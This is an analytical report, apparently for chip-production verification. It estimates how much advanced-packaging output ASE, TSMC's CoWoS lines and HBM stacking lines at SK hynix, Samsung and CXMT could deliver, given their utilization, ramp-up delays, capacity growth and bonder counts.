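| ASE, first quarter 2026 | About 80% | 60–68% |
| ASE, second quarter 2026 | 80–85% | 60–72% |
| A single full line | 95–100% (assumed) | 71–85% |

If the plants closed at weekends and the companies also left those hours out of the denominator, ASE's running fraction in the second quarter would be only 43–52%. If the companies instead divided by calendar time, it would be the reported 80–85%, almost twice as high.

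An estimate for a line that always has work should start from the bottom row of the table. The company averages include machines that are waiting for orders or qualification, or that are suited to products not currently in demand. A government that built a packaging line for its own chips would be unlikely to keep machines for a seasonal phone market.

### Working through Lunar New Year

The table depends on the assumption that the plants never close. The Philippine packager in the previous section did run three 8-hour shifts a day, seven days a week. The evidence for ASE is indirect and comes from Lunar New Year, Taiwan's longest public holiday.

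Gross margin in ASE's packaging and testing business fell from 26.3% to 26% in the first quarter of 2026. Hsiang attributed this mainly to higher labour rates during the holiday and more depreciation on equipment for the coming expansion. ASE probably kept its lines running over the holiday, since it paid extra for labour.

Hsiang also said that the quarter had fewer working days, but this probably does not mean that every plant closed for a week. The first quarter of 2026 had 90 days and the previous quarter had 92, so even a plant that never closed would have lost 2% of its time. ASE's packaging and testing revenue still rose by 2%, or nearly 5% per calendar day. If every plant had closed for a week, ASE would have needed about 14% more revenue on each remaining day than in the previous quarter, at about the same reported utilization. New machines, prices and a weaker currency could explain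 some of that increase, but probably not all of it.

The company's costs show why it would choose to stay open on holidays. In its third-quarter release, ASE Technology (2026) put packaging and testing labour costs at 13% of revenue and materials at 27%. Depreciation, amortization and rent came to another 13%, most of which the company has to bear even when its machines are idle. The remaining production costs were about 16%. If ASE pays double wages on a holiday and all costs except depreciation, amortization and rent vary with output, each NT$100 of holiday revenue would cost NT$27 in materials, NT$26 in labour and NT$16 in other costs. That leaves about NT$30, which ASE would forgo by closing for the day.

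The same reasoning favours running at night, when the extra pay is normally smaller than on a major holiday, but only while there are orders to fill. A packager with a half-empty wire-bonding line could save labour by cancelling a shift.

For a busy line at a large contract packager, the most reasonable assumption is a scheduled share close to 100%. ASE pays extra to work through its country's main holiday and says it cannot keep up with demand, which would be hard to reconcile with running only one shift. However, working through the holiday does not prove that ASE runs its lines at night, and it may not have kept every line open.

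Wu said that ASE has fully automated lines for most of its general products. Such lines are easier to staff around the clock because they need fewer operators per machine, although they still need technicians to clear faults. An inspector would therefore find less evidence of a night shift in such a plant's payroll or car park.

### Lines that arrive as complete sets

ASE's newest lines show how long a ramp-up can take at an experienced packager. Much of its LEAP work is "on-substrate" (OS) work, in which another company joins the dies on an interposer and ASE mounts the result on a substrate. In 2026 ASE was also preparing "full-process" lines to do the earlier steps of a CoWoS-like package as well.

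According to Hsiang, ASE has to install LEAP lines at scale, as a full set of different machines, but it can add wire bonders and testers in small numbers. A new wire bonder can join a row of identical machines that already run a proven process, and it starts generating revenue as soon as it performs as well as they do. The machines on a full-process line can't generate revenue until all of them work.

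Suppose a plant receives one machine a month for ten months, and each takes a month to set up. If all ten are wire bonders, they will have put in 45 machine-months of production by the end of the tenth month. If each machine does a different step of one line, they will have produced nothing by then, and engineers will still have to tune the line as a whole.

Hsiang said on ASE's 29 April 2026 call that the full-process lines were still being tuned and qualified, and that their revenue would come mostly in the fourth quarter. Joseph Tung, the chief financial officer, added that ASE was still working on yield. The fourth quarter began five months after the call. For machines already in place in early January, the wait until then would have been about nine months.

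In the ramp-up model from the first section, a line that makes nothing for nine months and then takes three to reach full output produces 12.5% of a full year's output in its first twelve months. If the wait is six months, it produces 37.5%. Both are below the 50% in the earlier example. The three-month rise is a guess, and it may be too short for a process that ASE was still learning.

ASE's revenue forecast leads to a similar estimate. The company expected $300 million from full-process work in 2026, mostly in the fourth quarter. If "mostly" means 60–80%, fourth-quarter revenue would be equivalent to $720–960 million a year. Revenue for the whole of 2026 would be only 31–42% of that rate, so an analyst who counted the machines in December and assumed they had run at the fourth-quarter rate all year would overestimate their 2026 output by a factor of 2.4–3.2.

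The company's work on panels, large rectangular sheets that carry many packages at once, also followed a slow schedule. Tung said in April that ASE had installed an automated pilot line for customers to qualify, and that he expected small production volumes the following year. In July, Wu expected ASE's automated panel line to begin production by the first quarter of 2027. If they meant the same line, at least eight months would pass between installation and the first small volumes.

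These delays begin when the machines arrive, but a packager may first have to construct a building for them. Hsiang said in July that ASE's ability to install equipment and complete buildings limited its growth. Tung said ASE had 13 new construction projects and was converting eight existing factories. He planned to spend $4 billion of that year's $10.5 billion in capital expenditure on buildings and facilities. An analyst who works from sales records should therefore allow for machines that sit in storage until their cleanroom is ready.

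During an expansion like this, a machine count taken near the end of a year is an especially unreliable guide to that year's output. In April Tung announced about $600 million of additional machinery, much of it for testing dies before packaging. ASE planned to deploy it in the fourth quarter to support growth in 2027, so a December inspection would count all of it even though it was never meant to contribute much in 2026.

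### Faster installation in the third quarter

In April Hsiang said ASE had limited scope to bring capacity forward. In July the company told investors to expect packaging and testing revenue to grow by 11–13% in the third quarter, but it grew by 20.1%, to NT$151.5 billion. In the stock commentary *ASX's LEAP Demand Accelerates*, Mukherjee (2026) attributes ASE's record revenue partly to faster-than-expected installation of LEAP capacity. The Taiwanese outlet SETN also reported that more capacity had come on stream than expected (*LEAP放量吞CPU大單 ！「這封測大廠」毛利率衝破30% 目標價喊上1050元*, 2026).

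Revenue was 6–8% above the guided range. If all of the difference came from volume, it equals about two months of expansion at the growth rate ASE had forecast. Higher prices may account for part of it, since Tung had described the pricing environment in July as very friendly, so two months is closer to an upper limit on how much time ASE gained.

The gain seems to have come from ASE installing more of the equipment it already knew how to run, while the new full-process lines stayed on their original schedule. ASE raised its 2026 forecast for all LEAP revenue from over $3.5 billion in April to $3.7 billion in July and more than $4 billion in October. Its full-process forecast was $300 million in April and July, and Mukherjee still gives $300 million after the third-quarter results, though there could be a small improvement that the rounded figure doesn't show.

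ASE's packaging and testing revenue kept rising in the fourth quarter, reaching NT$56.8 billion in October, up 7.9% on September (ASE Technology, 2026). October is a day longer than September, so daily revenue rose by about 4%. That is consistent with the expected ramp but cannot confirm it, because full-process revenue of $180–240 million for the quarter would average NT$1.9–2.6 billion a month, or 3–4% of ASE's October total. Ordinary growth elsewhere in the company could easily hide a delay.

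The three months of installation in the earlier example may still be reasonable for additional machines on a proven line. Six to nine months is a better assumption for a packager's first line of a new type, even if the packager has strong demand, ample money and decades of experience. A concealed operator without that experience would probably need longer. ASE's faster installation in the third quarter gives little reason to shorten the time allowed for tuning.

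## TSMC's CoWoS lines, 2022–2026

TSMC doesn't publish utilization for its CoWoS lines, and its executives usually say only whether capacity is tight. The published utilization percentages come from the Taiwanese trade press, which rarely names its sources. Figures for these lines ought to be clearer than the averages that ASE and Amkor report, which cover many kinds of machine. The CoWoS lines run versions of a single process, mostly for AI processors.

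### Full in 2022, 60% in 2025, short in 2026

In June 2022, Ho and Shen reported that orders for AI and other high-performance processors had brought the lines to nearly 100% utilization (*TSMC runs CoWoS packaging lines at nearly full utilization*). On 5 August 2025, Chen and Chen relayed a figure of 60% (*CoWoS capacity utilization reportedly only 60% amid AI boom*). By June 2026, TSMC could not keep up with orders, and institutional investors put the gap between supply and demand at about 20%, according to TrendForce (*TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%*, 2026).

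These percentages describe lines of very different size. The industry measures CoWoS capacity in 12-inch wafers a month, and each wafer holds the interposers for several packages. TrendForce reported that TSMC expects this capacity to grow by an average of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about nineteenfold in total. The 2027 figure in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) implies that capacity was roughly 10,600 wafers a month in 2022. If capacity rose steadily during 2025, it was probably near 59,000 in August. At 60% utilization, the lines would still have processed more than three times as many wafers a month as the lines running at full capacity in 2022.

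### The evidence for the 60%

Chen and Chen attributed the 60% figure only to reports that had "emerged". They named no source, plant or period, and treated the figure as uncertain. Two items from the following week partly support it. *TSMC fine-tunes advanced packaging, delays projects, and trims low-return ops*, by Chen and Hsiao, reported that TSMC was merging its AP5 packaging facilities. Nystedt (2025), summarizing a press report on social media, said TSMC was combining two plants at that site, AP5A and AP5B, because of falling utilization.

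These accounts may not be independent. Monica Chen co-wrote both articles, and Nystedt posted his summary the day the second came out, so he may have been summarizing it. Unused capacity at AP5 is plausible, but the only evidence for the 60% figure across all of TSMC's CoWoS lines is one unattributed claim.

TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave a different impression both before and after. In the *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), on 17 July, he said the company was still trying to "narrow the gap" in CoWoS. He avoided the word "balance" because analysts had misunderstood it the last time. In the *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), in October, he described AI-related capacity as "very tight" in both packaging and chipmaking. Neither remark was a direct denial, and TSMC does not seem to have issued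 one. Chen and Chen do not seem to have corrected the figure either. Wei has a reason to reassure investors, and in October he declined to say how much CoWoS capacity TSMC would add.

The 60% figure is harder to believe when converted to wafers. At 60% of 59,000, TSMC would have been processing about 35,000 wafers a month in August, less than it could have handled at the start of the year. Yet in March, TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Capacity Will Continuously Adjust to Meet Actual Demand* (2025) had projected that total CoWoS demand would double in 2025. Utilization may have dipped briefly, but any dip was over by early December, when TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked, OSAT Partners Step up* (2025) reported that TSMC's lines were full and fully booked.

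### Why a line in demand might sit idle

Supply-chain insiders gave Chen and Chen two possible explanations. TSMC might have expanded faster than demand grew, or Nvidia and other customers might have temporarily reduced the number of wafers they wanted processed. The lines were full in December, which fits the second explanation better, because a large excess of capacity would probably have taken longer to fill.

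TrendForce had blamed an earlier adjustment of CoWoS capacity, in March 2025, on overbooking. When packaging is scarce, customers may order more than they need in order to secure a place in the queue, then cut their orders once supply improves. Utilization can then fall quickly even though end demand hardly changes.

Overbooking also casts doubt on the 20% shortage. Wei told analysts in July 2026 that he believed each customer's forecast but that "all the truth together is not a truth", according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). If supply meets 80% of stated demand and customers are overstating their needs by a quarter, there is no shortage. The shortage was probably real, since Wei also said that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. But TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports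 that less than a month later Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, said the company was getting "very close" to meeting demand.

Alternatively, some lines may have been full while others were not. CoWoS-S uses a single piece of silicon as the interposer, while CoWoS-L joins the dies with small silicon bridges set in an organic layer. Saleem, in *Morgan Stanley*, cites the bank's analysts as saying that AMD and Broadcom were giving up CoWoS-S capacity, which Nvidia could convert to CoWoS-L. By December 2025, CoWoS-S was also in short supply, and TSMC was reallocating equipment to make more of it. If half the capacity had been CoWoS-L at full utilization and the other half CoWoS-S at 20%, average utilization would have been 60%.

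Machines that were not yet in use could have had the same effect. According to Nystedt's summary, much of the equipment for AP8, a new packaging plant in southern Taiwan, had arrived, but TSMC had delayed installing it. If the 60% figure included such machines, 63% of total capacity could have been running at 95% utilization while the other 37% had not started. Nobody has published enough detail to choose between these explanations.

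No one stated what the utilization percentages were measured against, either. Trade reports probably compare wafers processed with a monthly capacity that already allows for downtime. If so, "100%" may correspond to the 68–86% of scheduled hours estimated earlier for a single-product line limited by its bonders. A reported 60% would then mean 41–52% of all hours if the plants never close. In November 2025, Chen and Chen described round-the-clock production in *TSMC ramps 3/2nm and CoWoS capacity amid 24-hour production push*, but that would be a change only if the CoWoS lines had previously closed for part of the day.

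The 2026 shortage is a good reason to assume full utilization when estimating output. The slack in 2025 only weakly supports assuming 60%, although it shows how much spare capacity might be available. A line running at 60% could raise its output by two-thirds without new machines.

### Year-end capacity and a year's output

When a line grows this fast, the choice of capacity figure can affect an output estimate more than utilization does. *TSMC denies Intel tie-up, announces CoWoS capacity doubling for 2025 AI boom* (Chen and Li, April 2025) reported that TSMC would double its CoWoS capacity that year. Press estimates of capacity at the end of 2024 differ. TrendForce's *TSMC’s Newly Acquired AP8 Facility in Southern Taiwan Rumored to Start Production* (2024) gives a little over 32,000 wafers a month, or nearly 40,000 with outsourced work. TweakTown's *TSMC's 5nm, 3nm production lines remain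 'fully loaded' in 1H 2025* gives over 36,000.

Suppose capacity rose in a straight line from 37,500 wafers a month to 75,000. The average over the year was 56,250, so full lines would have processed 675,000 wafers. An analyst who multiplied the year-end rate by twelve would get 900,000, a third too many. In general, if capacity grows steadily to *g* times its starting level, the overestimate is:

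*(g − 1) / (g + 1)*

If capacity grows by 26% over the year, the error is 12%, and if it doubles, the error is 33%. He said in August 2026 that TSMC had nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity in each of the past three years, so the same method would have overstated output by about a third each year. The error is larger if the new lines start late in the year. If all the extra capacity had started on 1 October, the year's output would have been 562,500 wafers, and the annualized year-end rate would have exceeded it by 60%.

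Even if utilization had really fallen to 60% for the whole third quarter, TSMC would have lost only about 73,000 wafers, or 11% of the year's 675,000. Applying the year-end rate to the whole year adds 225,000 wafers to the estimate.

Some forecasters do allow for growth during the year. In June 2025, DIGITIMES, the Taiwanese publisher that carried the 60% claim, forecast that TSMC would reach 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up 26%. A steady rise to that level gives about 947,000 wafers for the year. DIGITIMES forecast 1.313 million wafers worldwide, 28% of them from similar processes at other companies. That leaves 945,000 for CoWoS, nearly the same as the steady-rise figure.

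In August 2026, TrendForce relayed a claim that Nvidia had reserved 800,000–850,000 wafers for the year, more than 50% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. In the same article, TrendForce put capacity at about 70,000 wafers a month in 2025, rising to 130,000–140,000 by the end of 2026. If capacity rose steadily through 2026, TSMC could process 1.2–1.26 million wafers that year, and Nvidia's share would be 63–71%. If the year-end rate is applied to all twelve months, the share is 48–54%. "More than 50%" is compatible with both ranges, but someone may have calculated it from the year-end rate. An analyst who used that percentage to estimate how many wafers remained for other customers could be wrong by a factor of two.

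### Capacity estimates for the same date

The year-end figures are uncertain too. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan, Projected to Nearly Triple* (2024) forecast 90,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gave over 106,000 for the year, and Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* gave over 130,000.

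| When published | Source | End of 2025, wafers a month | End of 2026, wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | TweakTown | Over 90,000 | |
| September 2024 | TrendForce | About 70,000 | |
| December 2024 | TrendForce | | 90,000 |
| June 2025 | DIGITIMES | About 70,000 (implied) | 88,000 |
| August 2025 | Chen and Chen | 65,000–75,000 | About 100,000 |
| December 2025 | TrendForce | 75,000–80,000 | 120,000–130,000 |
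| June 2026 | TrendForce | | 120,000–140,000 |
| August 2026 | TrendForce | About 70,000 | 130,000–140,000 |
| October 2026 | Tom's Hardware | | Over 106,000 |
| October 2026 | Asianet Newsable | | Over 130,000 |

The highest forecast for the end of 2026 is 59% above the lowest. Much of that spread exists because TSMC changed its plans and expanded more than anyone in mid-2025 had expected. That change can't explain why the two October figures differ by about a quarter. One may be an average for the year and the other a year-end rate. A steady rise from 77,500 to 135,000, the midpoints of the December 2025 and August 2026 ranges, averages 106,250. The match could be a coincidence, because neither outlet explained what its figure measured.

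Outsourced work causes similar confusion. Including it raised the end-2024 estimate by 25%, from 32,000 to 40,000, and either figure could be quoted as "CoWoS capacity".

An inspector also needs to estimate output in packages rather than wafers, and packages are getting larger. Their size is usually given in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 square millimetres. Going by area alone, a 12-inch wafer has room for at most 15 interposers of 5.5 reticles, the size that TSMC now makes in volume, but only five of the 14-reticle size that it plans for 2028. A line could therefore run the same number of wafers with the same machines and deliver a third as many packages. Yield, which he put at 98–99% for the 5.5-reticle product, matters much less here.

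Larger products can also move the bottleneck to testing. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's Blackwell processors take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and that the next generation could take seven times as long.

### A display factory becomes a packaging plant

To add capacity, TSMC bought the existing factory that became its AP8 plant from Innolux, a Taiwanese display maker, in mid-August 2024 for NT$17.14 billion. According to TrendForce's 2024 account, the main reason was to avoid a lengthy environmental assessment. The building needed only internal changes, and suppliers were working on the equipment within a month of the purchase.

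| Step | Plan in September 2024 | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | August 2024 | August 2024 |
| Equipment arrives | From April 2025 | Much of it by August 2025 |
| Move-in begins | From April 2025 | October–December 2025 |
| Trial production | About one quarter | Not reported |
| Production | Second half of 2025 | 2026 at the earliest (inferred) |

In March 2025 the plan was still on schedule, with equipment due from April and volume production possible in the second half of the year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Speeds Up AP7 and AP8 Build-Outs, Targets Doubling SoIC Capacity* (2025). TweakTown, a smaller outlet, reported in *TSMC to begin equipment move-in at its biggest CoWoS packaging plant* that TSMC would install 2,000 machines by year-end.

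According to Nystedt's August summary, installation had been delayed to the end of 2025, and TrendForce reported in December that equipment move-in had begun that quarter. The two accounts agree if the machines spent the intervening months in storage. An estimate based on deliveries would have counted capacity at AP8 long before the plant could produce anything.

The dates of first output and full volume are uncertain. If move-in began between October and early December 2025 and trial production took a further quarter, AP8 could hardly have sold anything before 2026. If installation took another three months, first output would fall between April and June 2026, 20–22 months after the purchase. In *TSMC reshapes advanced packaging expansion, shifting AP8, AP7, and US fab plans*, Chen and Chen reported more changes in January, so even those dates may be too early for some of the building.

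TSMC postponed the installation the same summer the press was reporting slack CoWoS lines, so it may have been in no hurry. The delay therefore doesn't prove that conversion is slow. The original plan allowed eight months from purchase to the first equipment, and an operator who needed the output might have kept to it.

### A new building and a reused line

AP7, in Chiayi, is a useful comparison because TSMC built it from scratch. Construction began in May 2024, three months before TSMC bought AP8. Workers then found archaeological remains on the site of the first phase, which delayed it and let the second phase go ahead first. TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging* (December 2025) reported that the second phase had recently begun installing and testing equipment, with production due in 2026. The first phase was due to receive equipment in 2026 and begin mass production in 2027.

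The new building, AP7, and the converted one, AP8, therefore received equipment in the same quarter, 17–19 months after construction began at AP7 and 14–16 months after TSMC bought AP8. In the plans, the gap was larger, with about 19 months for AP7 and eight for AP8. AP7's figure also leaves out the time TSMC needed for site approvals before construction. He had said in 2024 that TSMC was cutting the time to build a plant from the usual three to five years to less than two, so AP7 was quick by industry standards.

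The comparison applies to buildings more than to CoWoS lines. TSMC intends AP7 mainly for other processes, including one for Apple's processors and another that stacks dies directly on one another, so its second phase could reach volume production earlier or later than a CoWoS line in the same building would.

TSMC also added CoWoS capacity without a new clean room. Chen and Chen wrote in August 2025 that, during the first surge of AI demand, TSMC reused an InFO production line at Longtan for CoWoS because the two processes could share some equipment. InFO packaging connects a chip through thin wiring layers without a silicon interposer. TSMC's first orders for new machines were modest because it was unsure how long AI demand would last, and it placed large orders only when demand accelerated again.

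Chen and Chen don't give dates for this conversion or say how much capacity it added, so we can't work out how many months it took. Counting equipment sales could miss such a conversion, because the shared machines had already been recorded as InFO equipment, perhaps years earlier, and the sales records wouldn't show that they had started making CoWoS packages. An inspector would have to see what the line was processing to detect the change.

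An operator with an empty clean room still has to wait for machines. Chen reported lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment in July 2026, about as long as AP8's planned wait between purchase and first delivery. Buying a finished building can save a year of construction, but if the buyer waits until the purchase to order equipment, the building may stand empty for most of that year.

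AP8's plan allowed roughly three to eight months from the first deliveries to production. Adding that to the lead time gives 10–17 months from order to first output in an existing clean room. If a suitable line with all its machines is already there, three to eight months may be enough. That is optimistic for a first attempt, since ASE's full-process lines needed about six to nine months after the equipment was in place. An operator who had quietly bought machines in advance could match the shorter time in a building never used for packaging.

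## HBM stacking lines in South Korea and China: from bonder delivery to usable output

A CoWoS line starts with finished processor dies and finished memory stacks. The plants that make the stacks face more obstacles than a CoWoS line does after their bonders arrive, because one bad die can spoil a whole stack and the accelerator maker tests samples before it accepts the product. A bonder can therefore run for months while the line produces little usable memory.

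### The steps of an HBM ramp

Companies disclose little about most of the steps. The durations in the table come from SK hynix and Samsung. These durations overlap because engineers keep tuning the process while the customer tests its output.

| Step | What happens | Known duration |
|---|---|---|
| Order to accepted machine | The vendor builds, delivers and installs the bonder, and the buyer inspects it | 77 and 86 days in two SK hynix contracts, if they cover installation |
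| Process tuning | Engineers adjust heat, pressure, alignment and underfill for the product | About four months or more for SK hynix's HBM4 |
| Customer qualification | The accelerator maker tests sample stacks | Up to nine months for SK hynix's HBM4, about 19 for Samsung's HBM3E |
| Rising yield | The share of good stacks climbs to its long-run level | No public figure |

A bonder maker that is new to a customer has to pass another test before these steps begin. Hanwha Semitech's machine passed SK hynix's final quality check in March 2025, and the company then received two contracts worth 21 billion won each within half a month, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Semitek signs TC Bonder contract for SK Hynix HBM manufacturing*. A buyer that reorders a model it already uses skips this test, but a buyer that has lost its usual supplier, for example through sanctions, has to repeat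 it with a new supplier.

### SK hynix's order with a September deadline

On 8 June 2026 Hanmi disclosed a contract worth 44.2 billion won (about $29 million) to supply SK hynix with bonders for HBM4, the sixth generation of high-bandwidth memory. At the usual price of about 3 billion won each, that would buy roughly 15 machines. The contract runs for 86 days, from 8 June to 2 September, according to 김's *SK하이닉스, 한미반도체에 TC본더 442억원 발주…HBM4 생산 확대 신호탄*.

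Accounts differ on what Hanmi has to finish by early September. Hong (2026), in *Hanmi Semiconductor wins 44.2 billion won HBM4 bonder order*, calls 2 September the delivery deadline. The Korea Herald's *SK hynix orders new equipment worth 44.2 bln won for next-gen HBM4* mentions only supply "through early September". *SK hynix's 44.2 billion won Griffin order* (2026), an unsigned article, cites the Korean trade outlet The Elec as reporting that Hanmi must complete delivery, installation, test operation and inspection by 2 September.

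The unsigned article also describes the deadline as covering qualification, but that seems to be its own inference. Qualification involves much more than inspecting a new machine. SK hynix could accept a bonder because it places test dies accurately and at the promised speed, and still not know whether Nvidia will accept the stacks it makes. At most, the date shows that SK hynix planned to have working machines in September.

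A 2026 estimate also depends heavily on whether the order's date is taken to mean "delivered" or "installed and inspected". Suppose an accepted bonder needs 30 days of tuning before it joins production. If SK hynix accepts the machines on 2 September, they work for 90 days before the end of the year. If they only arrive that day and installation takes 60 days, they work for 30. The order would therefore add three times as much output in 2026 in the first case as in the second, but only about 15% more cumulative output by the end of 2027.

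Either way, 86 days is quick, since lead times for packaging equipment that summer were at least seven to nine months. An earlier Hanmi contract, for about three bonders, ran 77 days, from 14 January to 1 April, according to 김 in *SK하이닉스, 한미반도체에 TC본더 발주…97억원 규모*. Five times as many machines took only nine days longer, so Hanmi had probably started building them before it signed, or had workers and parts to spare. Hong gives some support for spare capacity, reporting that Hanmi's first-quarter sales were 65.5% lower than a year earlier, a fall that observers blamed largely on customers delaying orders as they moved to HBM4.

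Hanmi may not keep up that pace. It has warned that demand for bonders could exceed supply from 2027 (Hsiao, 2026, *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag*). An operator who has not ordered by then could wait much longer than three months.

The machines' destination is uncertain too. *한미반도체, 442억 SK하이닉스 HBM4 본딩 장비 수주* (권, 2026) reports that they will go to SK hynix's back-end plant in Cheongju. Industry sources cited by The Korea Herald expected them to go to M15X, the company's new memory plant in the same city. An inspector who visited the wrong plant might wrongly conclude that the bonders had not arrived.

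SK hynix began making HBM4 in September 2025, so an analyst who dated the ramp from the June 2026 order would be nine months late. The first stacks almost certainly came from bonders the company already owned. In the first half of 2025 it signed contracts worth about 134 billion won with Hanmi and Hanwha, enough for about 45 bonders at the usual price. In the second half it bought almost nothing from them, although it ordered seven machines from ASMPT in November, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025).

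Each of the seven ASMPT machines has two bonding heads. An analyst who counts the machines as seven bonders has to use the combined speed of both heads, because using the speed of one head would halve the estimate.

### When SK hynix started making HBM4

The Korea Herald dates SK hynix's mass production of HBM4 to September 2025. But in January 2026, 박 reported in *한미반도체, SK하이닉스에 96억원 규모 TC 본더 공급* that SK hynix was supplying Nvidia with large numbers of paid samples, that the two companies were still finishing their joint optimization of the product, and that SK hynix would probably start making the final version early that year. On 5 June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that SK hynix, Samsung and Micron had all passed Nvidia's tests and were in mass production.

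Qualification therefore took SK hynix at most nine months, counting from September. Huang didn't say when each company passed, so it may have taken less. According to 권, Samsung was the first in the industry to ship mass-produced HBM4, in February 2026, five months after SK hynix had supposedly begun mass production. Both claims can be true only if "mass production" means making stacks in quantity in one and shipping a final product in the other.

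SK hynix was selling sample stacks before qualification, in months when the first section's ramp model would count no output. If samples ran at 30% of the full rate for nine months, an estimate based on that model would be too low by the equivalent of 2.7 months of full output.

### Samsung's long wait for Nvidia

Samsung's HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, had a much harder time. In February 2024 Samsung announced a version with twelve DRAM layers, which it was already sampling to customers and planned to mass-produce in the first half of that year. In May 2024 the press reported that Samsung's HBM was failing Nvidia's tests because it ran too hot and used too much power, which Samsung disputed. Korean media reported that the twelve-layer version did not pass until September 2025, about 19 months after the announcement.

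Samsung had decades of memory experience, working bonders and a strong financial reason to hurry. But if the reported heat and power faults were real, running the bonders for more hours would not have helped much, because it would have produced more stacks with the same faults. Heat and power use depend on the design of the DRAM dies as well as on how well the stack carries heat away.

The bonders still had work during those 19 months, though. AMD's MI350 accelerators, announced in June 2025, used Samsung's twelve-layer HBM3E, so at least one large customer had accepted the product while Nvidia was still testing it. Samsung could also use the machines for other versions of HBM. An inspector would have seen busy bonders, but could not have told from the factory floor that the largest buyer was rejecting their output.

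An owner may also install machines well before it needs their output. Samsung is setting up a line of about 50 hybrid bonders at Pyeongtaek, with deliveries due to begin around the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Builds Hybrid Bonding Mass Production Line* (2026). TrendForce cites reports that put large-scale production in 2029 or around 2030. If both dates hold, the first machines will be in place for at least two years before the line reaches volume. Samsung will need some of that time to learn the new method, but the memory that requires it is also meant for a later generation of Nvidia processors. An operator that needed the stacks immediately might reach volume sooner, so the delay is poor evidence of how long hybrid bonding takes to learn.

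### What an operator without customers could skip

A government making HBM for its own accelerators would not need Nvidia's approval, but it would still need stacks that work. It would therefore help to know which parts of Samsung's 19 months were due to Nvidia's requirements and which to the physical difficulty of making working stacks.

Such an operator could relax the specification. If a stack overheats at full speed, it could run the stack at 80% speed and accept a slower accelerator. It could stack eight dies instead of twelve, which makes alignment and cooling easier. It could also accept more failures in service and keep spare accelerators as replacements. Nvidia has much less freedom because its customers pay for a stated performance and expect every unit to deliver it.

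A 1,000-hour life test, a common length for chips, takes about six weeks, however lenient the tester or urgent the project. If the stacks fail, engineers have to find the cause, change the die or the bonding process, make new samples and test again. If the manufacturer skips the test, operators will discover faulty stacks in the data centre instead, where a bad stack can take a working processor out of service with it.

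The operator's greatest advantage is being able to run the line during testing. If the line runs at half its full rate for six months of testing and the stacks pass, the operator has three months' worth of full output in storage, ready to use. If the stacks fail, it has wasted the dies. A commercial maker can also produce stacks during testing, as SK hynix's paid samples partly show, but it risks being left with stock that its customer won't buy.

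An operator with no outside customer could probably avoid most of a delay caused by demanding specifications, but very little of a delay caused by stacks that don't work. Samsung's case doesn't show how much of the delay came from each cause. AMD accepted the product no more than 16 months after the February 2024 announcement, which suggests that a different customer shortened the wait by at least three months, but AMD may have approved it long before announcing its accelerators.

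### CXMT and seven million stacks

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM maker, was making second-generation HBM in February 2026, comparable to what South Korean companies first made in 2016, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). It was reportedly skipping an intermediate version to develop HBM3, which would leave it three to four years behind SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. Press reports in 2024 named the Chinese contract packager Tongfu Microelectronics as its partner for early HBM samples. Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI accelerators, announced plans for its own HBM in September 2025. AI Frontiers says the main manufacturer of Huawei's HBM could be CXMT, or Huawei working with collaborators.

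AI Frontiers' best guess is that Chinese companies can produce about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, mostly HBM3, enough for about 600,000 accelerators, assuming eight stacks per accelerator and a 70% yield. The arithmetic works only if "dies" means stacks, because 7 million divided by eight, times 70%, is 612,500. If the figure meant single DRAM dies, eight to a stack, it would be enough for only about 77,000 accelerators.

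The 70% is the share of packaged accelerators that work, not the yield of CXMT's stacks. AI Frontiers also applies it inconsistently. It estimates that Huawei and other Chinese buyers stockpiled 13 million Samsung stacks before US export controls took effect, enough for about 1.6 million accelerators. That figure assumes eight stacks per accelerator but leaves out the 70% yield, which would reduce it to about 1.1 million.

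| Reading of the estimate | Working accelerators |
|---|---|
| 7 million stacks made in 2026, 70% yield | About 610,000 |
| 7 million stacks made in 2026, no packaging losses | 875,000 |
| 7 million single dies, eight per stack, 70% yield | About 77,000 |
| 13 million stockpiled stacks, no packaging losses | About 1.6 million |
| 13 million stockpiled stacks, 70% yield | About 1.1 million |

AI Frontiers calls its production estimates highly uncertain, and the ramp-up is another reason to doubt them. A company still making second-generation HBM in February would have to develop HBM3, qualify it and reach volume production within the same year. If the new lines made nothing for three months and then ramped up steadily to full output over the next six, they would deliver 50% of a full year's output in 2026. To make 7 million stacks, they would need capacity for 14 million a year, or 28 million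 if they made nothing for six months before the same ramp.

Only 12–15 bonders could produce seven million eight-die stacks in a year. The finished stacks contain 56 million dies, but if 98% of placements succeed, about 15% of stacks fail, so the bonders have to place 66 million. This estimate assumes that each bonder places 750 dies an hour and runs product 68–86% of the time in a plant that never closes. A line that managed only half a year's output in 2026 would need 23–29 bonders. At 500 dies an hour, the range for a full year would be 17–22.

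The about 15 machines that SK hynix ordered in June could therefore stack roughly as much HBM as AI Frontiers expects all of China to make in 2026. The bonder speeds used in this comparison date from 2022 and are for another company's machines, so it could be off by a factor of two. Even so, a shortage of bonders is unlikely to limit Chinese HBM production, and a concealed line would not need many of them.

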